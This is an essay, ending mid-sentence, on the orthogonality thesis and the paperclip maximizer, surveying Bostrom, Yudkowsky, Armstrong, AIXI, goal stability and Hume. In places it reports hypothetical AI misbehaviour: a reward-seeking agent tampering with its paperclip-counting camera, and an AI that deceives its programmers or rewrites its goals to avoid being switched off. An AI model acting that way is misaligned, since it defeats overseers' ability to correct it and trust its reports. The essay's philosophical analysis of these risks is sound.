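# The paperclip-maximizing agent and the orthogonality thesis: the argument and its reception among philosophers

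## What the claim says and what it leaves open

The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal, meaning the thing it ultimately wants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." In geometry, orthogonal lines meet at right angles. On a graph with intelligence along one axis and goals along the other, a point can move along one axis without changing its position on the other.

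The standard illustration is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined agent whose only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. Many people balk at it because the agent seems both brilliant and idiotic, able to outwit any government but using that ability only to make paperclips. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such an agent could exist, whether reason or morality would lead it to abandon its goal, and whether any of this applies to the machines people are building. In some of these disagreements, people are using the same name for different claims.

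### Where the paperclips came from

The example appears in Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a paper about superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom argues that such an intellect could exist without humanlike motives. It might serve humanity with no urge to rebel, or it might have as its sole goal "something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, Bostrom uses the paperclip example again to show how such a machine might come to exist. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

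It is unclear who first thought of the paperclip example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and one of the thesis's main defenders, said "As far as I know, it's me" in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), a podcast conversation published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He added that it could still be Bostrom. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an AI Alignment Forum wiki entry by Multicore, Dixon-Luinenburg and Raemon, credits Yudkowsky with the first mention, on the Extropians mailing list. A message by Yudkowsky from March 2003 does mention an AI devoted to making endless paperclips, but Bostrom presented his paper that summer and must have written it earlier, so the dates do not show who was first. The philosophy paper *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) credits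 Bostrom.

Yudkowsky's story also differs from Bostrom's. In the version Yudkowsky told Harris, the developers don't have paperclips in mind. They want something sensible, fail to get it into the machine, and end up with an effectively random utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers). Its maximum happens to be a tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip, which is why the wiki's newer name for the agent is "squiggle maximizer". The difference matters a good deal for estimating how probable a brilliant agent with a worthless goal is, but not for whether such an agent is possible.

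### Goals, intelligence and rationality

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, define final goals as those an AI values in their own right and instrumental goals as means to them. A paperclip maximizer has one final goal. It would want steel, electricity and a knowledge of metallurgy only as means to that goal, and would drop any of them if it found a better way to make paperclips. Something that is only a means for one agent can be a final goal for another. *Orthogonality*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of two neighbours who learn carpentry, one to have a table and the other for pleasure.

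The orthogonality thesis covers only final goals. Bostrom also defends a companion thesis, instrumental convergence, which is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, whatever those ends are. Stuart Armstrong, who defends a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), thinks "efficiency" would be a better word. His test is whether the agent can achieve its goals in a wide range of situations, regardless of how it works internally.

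Bostrom deliberately avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it in a thicker sense, in which a rational agent must also have reasonable ends. Derek Parfit, for example, argued that certain basic preferences are irrational even in someone who reasons flawlessly about means. Bostrom takes no side on that. The paperclip maximizer may well lack something that full rationality requires, but the thesis can still be true if the agent can predict and plan without it. So in the statement that a perfectly rational agent could want nothing but paperclips, "rational" has to mean instrumentally rational, meaning good at getting what it wants. In the thicker sense, the statement is much more contentious, and Bostrom did not make it. He chose the thinner notion because he wanted to work out what different kinds of systems would do, and a system that is unreasonable by a philosopher's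 standard may still be very powerful.

This definition does not make the thesis true by stipulation, though Armstrong grants that some readers, such as moral anti-realists, may find the thesis too obvious to need a defence. The thesis would be false if no mind could become good at planning across many fields without also coming to care about certain things. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, thinks a critic has to show that some problem-solving abilities, or the learning of them, require particular final goals. If a critic showed this, a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer might be impossible, and changing the definition would not make it possible.

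### Four claims under one name

People use "orthogonality" for at least four claims. Here they run roughly from the least demanding to the most:

- *Possibility claim*: somewhere among all possible minds there is a highly intelligent agent with a given goal. Some possible mind is brilliant and wants only paperclips.
- *Buildability claim*: if people can build highly intelligent agents at all, they could build them with almost any goal. A laboratory that could build a superintelligence to cure diseases could instead have built one to make paperclips.
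- *Strong form*: such an agent needs no defect or extra complication, and is as capable as any agent with another goal. The paperclip maximizer does science and examines its own thinking as well as an equally advanced agent devoted to human welfare.
- *Likelihood claim*: the AI systems that people actually build have a substantial chance of ending up with goals people would reject. A company that sets out to build a useful assistant runs a real risk of getting something that cares about paperclips, or about something equally worthless.

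Bostrom's 2012 statement is the possibility claim, which needs only one suitable mind for each goal. This makes it hard to refute by pointing at particular agents. Yudkowsky admits in *Orthogonality Thesis* that some AI designs could not easily take on a goal like making diamonds, and in the conversation with Harris that human values shift as humans get smarter. Neither fact counts against the possibility claim.

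Writers sometimes state a still weaker thesis. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* states it roughly as the claim that high intelligence does not *guarantee* any particular final goal, such as human welfare. That would be true even if intelligent agents could have only a few final goals, as long as there was more than one. Bostrom's thesis is that they could have nearly any final goal. Arguments about the danger of AI may not need a claim this strong. Dung observes that they require only that a superintelligence could have bad goals, which follows from Bostrom's thesis but might be true without it.

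Armstrong adds the claim that people could build such agents. A mind could be possible even if no human project would ever produce it, so he argues for this buildability claim separately from the claim that such agents can exist. He admits that his arguments make buildability more likely but don't prove it. The claim would fail mildly if no superintelligence of human design could have certain large categories of goals, which Armstrong calls "incompleteness." It would fail drastically if every such superintelligence ended up with one of a small set of goals, which he calls "convergence." He considers convergence very unlikely and is less sure about incompleteness.

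Yudkowsky defends the strong form, and explains it with a bribe. Suppose that aliens offered humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual trouble in working out how to make a great many. According to the strong form, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at it as the people taking the bribe. The strong form would be false if the agent could keep its goal only by means of some blind spot, a damaged capacity for reflection that stopped it from noticing how pointless paperclips are. The possibility claim might survive that discovery if the damage were slight, but the maximizer would be duller than its rivals. (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström also write of a "strong" thesis and mean something else by it: that nearly every pairing of goal and intelligence is compatible in *every* environment.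 Their counterexamples depend on the agent's surroundings, and leave untouched the weaker thesis that each pairing is compatible in some environment.)

The likelihood claim needs further premises, because it does not follow from the possibility claim, the buildability claim and the strong form, even taken together. Those three could all be true in a world where every developer can reliably give an AI whatever goal the developer picks, and all of them pick human welfare. Paperclip maximizers would then be possible, buildable and as capable as any other AI, but nobody would build one.

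Dung reaches the same conclusion starting from a critic's argument. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to moral features of the world may be closely tied to learning in general, in which case a superintelligence would by default acquire moral abilities too. Dung points out that even if this made good goals very likely, it would not refute the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that bad goals be possible, but it would undermine the argument for danger.

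The buildability claim could also be false in a way that makes the outlook worse. According to Yudkowsky, who cautions that he may not be quoting correctly, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives some weight to the idea that only certain goals stay stable in a powerful AI, and that human-friendly goals may not be among them.

The missing premises concern how developers choose goals and how well their methods instil them. Bostrom supplied one in the 2012 paper when he wrote that it would be easier to create an AI that counts grains of sand or calculates digits of pi than one with humanlike values. Yudkowsky and Soares think instead that present training methods most readily produce goals that are complex, weird and unintended, and they add that this has nothing to do with the orthogonality thesis. Both views are claims about engineering and need their own evidence. A post on the Effective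 Altruism Forum, *a tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, objects that people go from claiming a mere possibility to claiming a substantial chance without giving such evidence.

Armstrong is modest about what the thesis means in practice. The first advanced AIs will come from a particular team, using particular methods and aiming at a narrow range of goals. For that team, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence will not produce good goals by itself.

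### Exceptions that defenders concede

"The Orthogonality thesis, taken literally, is false," Armstrong writes, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. Bostrom's "more or less" allows for such exceptions. An agent might want to be much less efficient, or want to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. Armstrong's most exact example uses Gödel statements, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, which a given reasoner cannot prove if it reasons consistently. If an agent's goal is to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it might become, that goal is mathematically incompatible with a change in intelligence.

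Bostrom gives the example of a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. Such a mind could still exist briefly, although Armstrong doubts that an agent with that goal would have become intelligent in the first place.

Some goals are also too complex for some minds. A very simple mind may not have the memory to hold very complex motivations, or the processing power to connect them to its decisions. Even a powerful mind cannot function on any reasonable scale if the description of its goal fills five planets' worth of material, or if it needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is.

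Yudkowsky excludes goals that dictate a way of thinking, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips. He also excludes goals that nobody could work out how to pursue, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Armstrong is more permissive and accepts even a logically impossible task as a goal an agent can have.

The exceptions to the orthogonality thesis are too limited to make it empty. They cover goals that interfere with the agent's thinking, are too unwieldy to use or are impossible to achieve. The goal "as many paperclips as possible" is short and easy to check, and it doesn't refer to the agent's mind, so none of the exceptions applies to it.

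### What does not follow

The thesis does not imply that all goals are equally good or that morality is relative. Yudkowsky presents it as a description of which minds could exist, not a judgment in favour of paperclips or against sapient life. Bostrom allows that there may be objective moral facts, even facts that move anyone who fully grasps them to act. An agent might still plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to fully grasp them. He takes some support from David Hume's view that belief alone cannot move anyone to act, but says the thesis does not depend on it.

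The thesis also does not imply that anyone can easily give an AI the goal they choose. Bostrom clarifies in a footnote that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, but that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal, whether arbitrary or respectful of humans, might be hard even for people who knew how to build the intelligence. Yudkowsky uses the thesis as a premise to conclude that people could build a nice AI, and that if they try and fail, the AI will not decide to be nice on its own.

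## How an agent that wants only paperclips would work

The simplest design for a paperclip maximizer comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The design has a world model, a utility function and a search, and only the utility function mentions paperclips. The world model predicts the outcomes of each policy, meaning each overall plan of action the agent could follow. The utility function gives every outcome a score. The search looks for the policy with the highest expected score, which is the average of the scores of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

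$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{o} P(o \mid \pi)\, U(o)$$

Here π is a policy and o is an outcome. P(o | π) is the world model's probability of that outcome if the agent follows that policy, and U(o) is the outcome's score. "Arg max" means "whichever policy makes the sum largest". For a paperclip maximizer, U(o) is the number of paperclips in o.

Suppose the agent has three policies to choose from. Policy A yields 1,000 paperclips with probability 0.9 and no staples. Policy B yields 300 paperclips and 600 staples for certain. Policy C yields 5,000 paperclips with probability 0.4 and 4,000 staples with probability 0.1.

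| Policy | Expected paperclips | Expected staples |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 | 0 |
| B | 300 | 600 |
| C | 0.4 × 5,000 = 2,000 | 0.1 × 4,000 = 400 |

A paperclip agent picks option C because it expects 2,000 paperclips from it, while a staple agent picks option B because it expects 600 staples. The two agents make the same predictions and run the same search, so a programmer could turn one into the other by changing what the agent counts.

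An agent could instead want only to have at least 500 paperclips. It would score an outcome 1 if it meets that target and 0 if it doesn't, so it would pick A, which has a 0.9 chance of success against C's 0.4. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, notes that some branches of AI usually represent goals as states that an agent either achieves or doesn't, such as having "enough paper clips" rather than as many as possible.

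The agent doesn't need to enjoy paperclips or be curious about anything else. It would still study physics if its world model were good enough to predict that the knowledge would later help it make more paperclips. Yudkowsky makes this point in reply to the objection that an agent without curiosity might never bother to study electromagnetism. He argues that anyone who raises the objection has identified a better policy for producing paperclips, which is to do some physics first, and that a competent agent would identify it too.

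Armstrong observes that the orthogonality thesis is trivially true of an AI of this kind if a programmer writes in its utility function, because the programmer could have written a different one. But he adds that many designs don't work like this. Neural networks, programs that evolve by artificial selection, and human beings have no separate utility function to replace (a neural network gets whatever goals it has from training). The formula also leaves out the hard part of being intelligent, since no real machine could examine every policy. Dennis points out that a machine short of time or memory may do better to settle quickly for a good action than to search for the best one. The example shows that goals and planning can be separated in a toy case with three options, but not that they can be separated in something highly intelligent.

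### AIXI, an ideal agent with a replaceable reward

Defenders of the thesis often cite AIXI, a mathematical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he describes it as the agent that scores highest on a formal measure of intelligence, roughly how well an agent performs across a very wide range of environments.

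AIXI acts in steps. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation together with a reward, which is just a number. It doesn't know what kind of environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives simpler ones more weight. Hutter traces this to two old philosophical rules: Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and William of Ockham's preference for the simplest. AIXI then picks the policy with the highest weighted average reward:

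$$\pi^{\mathrm{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V_{\nu}^{\pi}, \qquad V_{\nu}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\nu}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma_t r_t\Big]$$

Here ν is an environment, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. If one environment's program is ten bits longer than another's, it starts with about a thousandth of the weight. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, where r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount that keeps the total finite. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) writes out the calculation as alternating steps of choosing the best action and averaging over what the agent might then observe. As observations come in, the agent gives less weight to environments that predicted them badly.

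AIXI has the same design as the paperclip agent, except that its world model is extremely thorough and it maximizes reward instead of paperclips. Armstrong argues that any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal, and that AIXI's method works for any such signal. If AIXI were rewarded for making paperclips, it would plan as well as it would for any other goal.

One problem with using AIXI as proof is that no computer could run it, because no program can calculate all the weights and averages in the formula. Hutter reports that approximations of AIXI have learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being given the rules. That is some evidence that the method can be made practical, but these are small games.

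AIXI is also optimal in a narrower sense than people tend to claim. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), it earns the highest average reward when the average uses its own starting weights, but not the highest reward in every environment, and a bad choice of weights can ruin its performance. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", under which the agent starts with a strong belief that departing from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. If that policy yields reasonably high reward, the agent never departs from it and so never learns that the belief is false.

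For the paperclip maximizer, the most serious problem is that AIXI pursues a reward signal, not paperclips. Suppose a camera counts paperclips and sends the count to AIXI as its reward. If AIXI can get a higher number by tampering with the camera than by bending wire, it will do so. A true paperclip maximizer would tamper with the camera only if that led to more paperclips. Yudkowsky counts AIXI-tl, a version with limits on computing time and program length, among the designs that could not easily take on a goal like making diamonds, because it can only pursue direct functions of its sensory data.

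*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) partly closes this gap. It replaces AIXI's reward with a utility function that can be any continuous function of the agent's whole history of actions and percepts. This allows many more goals, and the paper proves that an optimal policy still exists. But the utility still depends on the agent's history rather than directly on the world, so if real paperclips and perfect fakes would produce the same history, the agent has to give them the same score.

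Armstrong claims that AIXI covers any measurable goal, but he says in a footnote that he is setting aside the difficulties of measuring a goal, so his claim assumes that those difficulties can be solved. AIXI is good evidence that planning of the highest quality can serve any reward, which counts against the view that brilliant planning must by its nature aim at something worthwhile. However, AIXI is neither a paperclip maximizer nor a mind that could exist.

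### Armstrong's case for agents that could exist and be built

Armstrong tries to get from impossible agents to possible ones with a thought experiment. Imagine a super-agent with AIXI's impractical resources and some goal G. Its task is to design an AI that could run in our universe and would achieve G as effectively as possible. If the super-agent would succeed, then such an AI can exist, and it doesn't matter that its designer can't. Armstrong concludes that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must believe that, for some goal G:

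- no efficient algorithm that could run in the real world has goal G;
- a being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one;
- a highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years and enormous knowledge of AI;
- a rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve G by its own efforts;
- the same is true of any alien society;
- no pattern of reinforcement learning could train an efficient agent to pursue G;
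- no evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce an efficient agent that pursues G.

Armstrong finds all of these claims extraordinarily strong. He says that the first implies the rest, which he lists to show how much the first commits someone to. The list is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since a person with a good reason to think that no capable mind could want only paperclips would accept all of it without much discomfort. The thought experiment has the same limitation, because even an unlimited designer can only find a capable paperclip agent if one is possible. Armstrong shows vividly what denying the thesis involves and asks for the reason behind the denial. That is a fair request, because the thesis's critics rarely say what would stop the super-agent.

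The claim that a human society could achieve G has some independent support, since whole societies have worked hard at strange projects. Armstrong thinks that denying it runs counter to everything we know about human nature. But he allows that a society might be motivated by a threat from some powerful being, in which case its final goal would be survival. Such cases are evidence that intelligent beings can pursue nearly anything as a means, but the orthogonality thesis is about their final goals.

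To argue that such an agent could be built, Armstrong starts with AIs of human-level ability and the range of goals that humans already have, including those of saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. He thinks people could build an AI with any goal that a person has ever had, for example by copying that person's brain in software. He then widens the range. Designers could take a charity worker obsessed with saving distant lives and replace the goal of "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips". They could also build an agent that exists only to frustrate another agent's plans, or combine two agents into one that pursues a compromise. He calls the change to the charity worker speculative, and it is, because a person's wish to save lives may be tied to many other things in their mind.

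Armstrong argues that superhuman AIs would not all converge on a few goals. If they did, a designer who wanted a different goal would be unable to build a superintelligence that shared it, even after foreseeing the problem and using every available trick to prevent it. Armstrong quotes an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. He also asks why designers' failures would narrow the range of goals rather than widen it, since accidents and bad programming could leave an AI with any goal.

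He has another argument that relies on an "Oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If an Oracle were connected to a human-level AI that wants paperclips, the AI could ask what each possible action would lead to and do whatever yields the most paperclips. Together they would be a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. This is the design from the start of the section, with the Oracle as an external world model. A critic of the argument has to say that nobody could build such an Oracle, or that it would lose its skill when someone used it for the wrong goal. The argument seems weakest where it relies on the AI to choose the questions. A human-level AI can only compare plans that it thinks to ask about, and coming up with plans takes a good deal of intelligence. The Oracle would therefore have to suggest plans as well as evaluate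 them, which would make it much more like an agent.

### Being paid for paperclips, and the number of possible minds

In Yudkowsky's story, aliens pay people for paperclips. The workers would have to work out how many paperclips a given policy would produce and how to find a policy that produces a lot. They would also grow food and eat, because starving people make few paperclips. An agent that wanted paperclips without being paid would have to answer the same two questions. Yudkowsky compares this with a goal that no one could pursue successfully, whatever the payment, which is to make a certain cryptographic code, computed from the quantum state of the entire universe, come out as zero as often as possible. An agent with that goal would be helpless, but only because the task is too hard.

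The argument is effective against the idea that a worthless goal makes an agent plan worse, but it gives less support to the claim that a mind could have such a goal as its final one. The people in the story want money, but they are still ordinary people with curiosity, friendships and a sense of proportion. Some of their skill at large projects may depend on caring about such things for their own sake. Yudkowsky answers that an agent can do anything useful as a means to its goal, which is plausible for science and for eating. The dispute is over whether this holds for every part of a highly capable mind.

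Armstrong suggests building the story's employer and employee into one AI. A simple component counts the paperclips and rewards or punishes a much cleverer component, which cares only about the reward. From the outside, the AI as a whole pursues paperclips. He says that the component in charge need not be particularly intelligent. But the cleverer component could instead fool the simple one or take control of the reward, just as AIXI might tamper with its camera. Armstrong thinks that if the cleverer component were anything like a human, it would soon adopt the simple component's goals as its own. If he is right, the problem goes away, but his claim is a guess about psychology.

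Another common argument starts from the number of possible minds. Human brains all share much the same design and make up a tiny part of the range of minds that could exist. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible descriptions. The claim that no possible mind wants only paperclips is false if even one of them describes such a mind.

Yudkowsky admits that the argument from the number of minds would work equally well for any property of a mind. Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, turns that admission into an objection. There are infinitely many whole numbers, but a theorem rules out any of them having two different prime factorizations. Theorems about minds might similarly rule out certain goals at high levels of ability. Geraschenko's example is circular preferences, as when someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to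 tea. No utility function can represent these, because three numbers can't each be larger than the next all the way round a circle. Defenders of the thesis told Geraschenko that circular preferences don't count as goals, but the argument from the number of minds would still support the possibility of minds that have them.

In his reply, Yudkowsky concedes that the argument proves too much if someone treats it as the whole case. He values it because it dislodges the assumption that "AI" names a single kind of creature with typical desires. He also points out that excluding circular preferences does not harm the thesis, since paperclip maximizers and friendly AIs would both remain. Geraschenko was not satisfied, and suspected that defenders were protecting the thesis by letting "goal" mean whatever a powerful mind is able to want, which would make the thesis true by definition. Geraschenko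 is right about this argument, because the number of possible minds is a reason to expect variety but not to expect that any particular combination exists.

### Whether the agent would keep its goal

One objection is that an agent able to rewrite itself might stop wanting paperclips. Defenders reply that the agent would use its present goal to judge any change to that goal. Yudkowsky gives the example of Gandhi, who does not want anyone to be murdered. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he can foresee that taking it would lead to murders.

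The worked example shows the same thing if it includes a policy D, under which the paperclip agent turns itself into a staple agent. The paperclip agent can predict that a staple agent would then choose policy B, so D would lead to 300 paperclips, while C would still lead to 2,000. It therefore rejects D without considering whether staples are a better goal. Philosophers of AI call a goal "reflectively stable" if an agent that has it, and is able to change it, would choose to keep it.

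Bostrom calls an agent's tendency to preserve its final goals "goal-content integrity" and counts it among the instrumental goals that nearly all intelligent agents would share. A sensible agent still changes its subgoals as it learns. Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping the final goal may be more fundamental than survival, because a program that can copy itself has little reason to avoid losing one copy as long as something keeps pursuing the same goal.

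He does not think the rule is absolute, and lists four situations in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose:

- *Social signalling*: if others can see an agent's goals, it may gain from having different ones. An agent that truly wants to keep its promises is easier to make deals with.
- *Social preferences*: others may care what the agent's goals are, and the agent may want to please or frustrate them.
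- *Preferences about its own goals*: an agent might want to become the kind of agent that is moved by compassion.
- *Storage costs*: if part of a goal takes up a lot of memory and hardly ever matters, the agent may delete it.

In footnotes he adds that an agent may need to restate its goal when its picture of the world changes. He also says that an agent which treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do might adopt an altruistic goal, because doing so would suggest that the others are doing the same. He grants that people sometimes change their final goals willingly. For example, someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, knowing that they will come to value the child for its own sake.

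A paperclip maximizer has little reason to change its goal to save storage space, because the goal is short, and by definition it has no preferences about its own goals. But its dealings with other agents could give it a reason. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip AI of roughly human intelligence whose programmers are thinking of switching it off. It could promise to look after them, but they know it would break the promise as soon as it safely could. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, because it calculates that it will make more paperclips this way than if they switch it off.

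The AI could do better by keeping its old goal and pretending to have the new one only if nobody could look inside it. Miller and colleagues imagine a villain who can scan the agent's utility function and threatens to destroy everything it values unless it changes that function. The agent's best move is then to actually change. They think an AI far more powerful than everyone around it would have little reason to alter its goal, while one among thousands of fierce competitors might give up nearly all of it. These cases show that an intelligent agent can rationally stop being a paperclip maximizer, but it does so because the change leads to more paperclips, not because it has come to see paperclips as pointless.

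All this assumes that an agent can reason reliably about agents like itself. AIXI doesn't help here because its formula doesn't allow for self-modification. Researchers have looked for designs for "tiling agents", named after tiles that repeat across a floor. Such an agent would approve of building successors that share its goal and would approve of their own successors. According to Yudkowsky, by early 2017 the most advanced designs could reason about themselves, handle uncertainty about logic and keep their goals. All of these designs left the choice of utility function open.

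These designs were also far too slow to be practical. Their computing time grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they reasoned about. If the time were exactly 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps, a statement of size 5 would take about four billion steps, and one of size 10 would take a number of steps with 309 digits. Yudkowsky argues that a critic must now claim that programmers can speed up these designs for an agent that protects sentient life but not for one that makes paperclips, which would be a strange asymmetry. A critic could instead doubt that anyone can speed them up, whatever the goal, in which case we would learn little from them about which goals a practical mind could keep.

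### What if the goal changes as the agent learns?

The Gandhi argument assumes that the agent knows what its goal means and has no reason to question it. The philosopher Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, rejects both assumptions. He describes the standard view as "the finality argument", which says that a rational agent judges every action by its final goal and so will never choose to change that goal. He objects that what a goal means to an agent, and whether the agent accepts it, depend on the agent's understanding of the world. He thinks it isn't enough to point out that humans change their goals, because defenders can reply that humans are badly organized and never had a single final goal.

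What the agent does depends on what it takes "paperclip" to mean. Totschnig, borrowing a question from the philosopher Steve Petersen, asks whether the bent wires a superintelligence goes on making are still paperclips once it has used up all the paper and everyone who might have clipped it. If the superintelligence decides that they aren't, it will stop well short of converting the universe. A programmer could try to avoid the question by specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes. Totschnig answers that technical terms depend on theories too. The definition of a metre refers to light, a vacuum and a second, and a goal stated in those terms could become as puzzling as an instruction to collect aether would be today.

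De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had already stated this problem precisely. He uses "ontology" to mean the set of things and states that an agent's world model contains. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. Its utility function now refers to things that its world model leaves out, and it cannot plan until it resolves the mismatch. AIXI avoids the problem because its reward arrives through the same channel whatever it believes about physics. De Blanc rejects this solution because an agent's builders care about the world rather than the reward signal, which is also why AIXI would make a poor paperclip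 maximizer.

In de Blanc's own solution, the agent looks for a map from the states of its new model to those of its old one, and scores each new state by the old state or states it corresponds to. A good map makes the two models match as closely as possible, so that both predict similar sensations and similar results from each action. De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five positions. The program matched the ends to the ends and split the new middle position almost evenly between the two old middle ones. The right-hand end kept a utility of 1 and every other position got 0, as common sense would suggest.

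De Blanc acknowledges that this is a very small example. The method is improvised, covers only one class of models, and becomes unworkable for large ones. The example shows that a goal can survive one change of world model, but not that it would survive every change. The problem also affects worthwhile goals, however. An agent devoted to human welfare would have to work out what "human" and "welfare" refer to in its new physics. That looks harder than identifying paperclips, which people could still count after the discovery of quantum mechanics.

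Totschnig expects an AI's interpretation of its goal to drift unpredictably. He concludes that both the hope of controlling a superintelligence by choosing its goal carefully and the fear of a paperclip AI are unfounded. His conclusion about the paperclip AI doesn't follow, because unpredictable drift could leave an AI making something just as worthless. Dennis, replying as a computer scientist, agrees that a superintelligence with such a rigid idea of a paperclip is hard to imagine, but she isn't convinced that this shows none could exist.

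Totschnig puts more weight on whether the agent would accept its goal. He argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are and would know that a goal gets its force from some value it serves. It would therefore adopt only goals it judged valid by the values it recognized. He thinks it would end up revising its original goal whether values come from objective facts, from reason, from the agent's evolution or from its own will.

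In the design described above, however, the utility function ranks the agent's options; it isn't a belief that the agent could find to be unsupported. Even if the agent knew everything that philosophers have written about justifying goals, and could predict which goals they would approve of, it would use this knowledge to make paperclips. Yudkowsky similarly says that a paperclip maximizer choosing new code for itself considers only how many paperclips the code will lead to, not whether the code is justified. Totschnig needs an argument that any general intelligence must be the kind of agent that acts only on goals it considers valid. He says that such an AI would have a notion of validity, but an agent can have that notion without being guided by it.

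Dennis raises a more practical doubt, that an agent could change its goal by mistake. The finality argument is only that an agent will never *knowingly* choose an action that changes its goal for the worse. No world model can be perfect, because a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality, so an agent could change its goal while doing something that looked harmless. Dennis also expects real AIs to use shortcuts instead of pure maximization, so some may even change their goals deliberately. This seems right, and it makes the paperclip maximizer's goal less durable than the Gandhi argument implies. But it gives no reason to expect that the mistakes would lead to better goals, and a cautious agent would put some effort into preventing them.

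Yudkowsky reports a possible reason for Christiano's doubt about which goals can stay stable. A powerful AI with limited computing power might have to retrain parts of itself, and would need a way to check that the retrained parts still serve its goal. Checking is easiest when the goal is a direct function of what the agent senses, such as a number arriving on a wire. It is harder when the goal is paperclips in the world. If only easily checked goals can be supervised well enough, an AI that wanted real paperclips might not last, while one that wanted a high reading on its paperclip counter might.

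Yudkowsky replies that Christiano's suspicion, if correct, would make the outlook worse. This answers anyone who hopes the suspicion will make AI safe, but it doesn't show that the suspicion is wrong. The tiling designs allow any utility function, but they need so much computation that they don't show which goals a practical machine could keep stable. If the suspicion is correct, the strong form of the thesis is false for paperclips, since an agent that wanted them would have a difficulty that an agent watching a counter would not.

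## Why knowledge alone may not supply a goal

In the designs described so far, evidence changes what the paperclip agent predicts but not how it ranks the outcomes. A critic may doubt that a real mind could work this way, and argue that a being that learned enough would learn that paperclips aren't worth much and start to want something else. Many philosophers have long distrusted this step from learning to wanting. Their doubts come from the *Treatise of Human Nature* by David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher.

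In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise*, Hume argues that reason alone can never move anyone to act. Reasoning can relate ideas, as arithmetic does, or trace causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts to learn what sum will pay his debt, but the answer wouldn't move him to act if he didn't care about the debt. Hume infers that reason can't hold a desire back either, since only a contrary impulse could do that and reason can't produce one. He concludes that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions," where "passions" covers desires as well as emotions.

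Hume also argues that passions can't be true or false. A belief represents the world and is false if the world is different, but anger doesn't represent anything, just as being thirsty or more than five feet tall doesn't. A passion is therefore unreasonable only in a loose sense, when it rests on a false belief or when someone acting on it chooses means that won't work. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it's delicious stops longing for it when he learns that it isn't. Without such a mistake, in his view, it isn't contrary to reason even to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

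The paperclip maximizer is similar to that person. If it wanted paperclips because it thought they made people happy, evidence that they don't could make it stop wanting them. But it wants paperclips for their own sake, so the desire doesn't depend on a false belief that evidence could correct.

### Three claims that go by Hume's name

People cite Hume for three different claims. The first, about psychology, is the Humean theory of motivation, according to which beliefs move people to act only in combination with some desire. The second, about reasons, is that people have a reason to do something only if it serves some desire of theirs. The third, about logic, is that no "ought" follows from premises that contain only "is". This last claim comes from the end of Hume's *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, where he complains that writers on morality pass from "is" to "ought" without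 explaining how.

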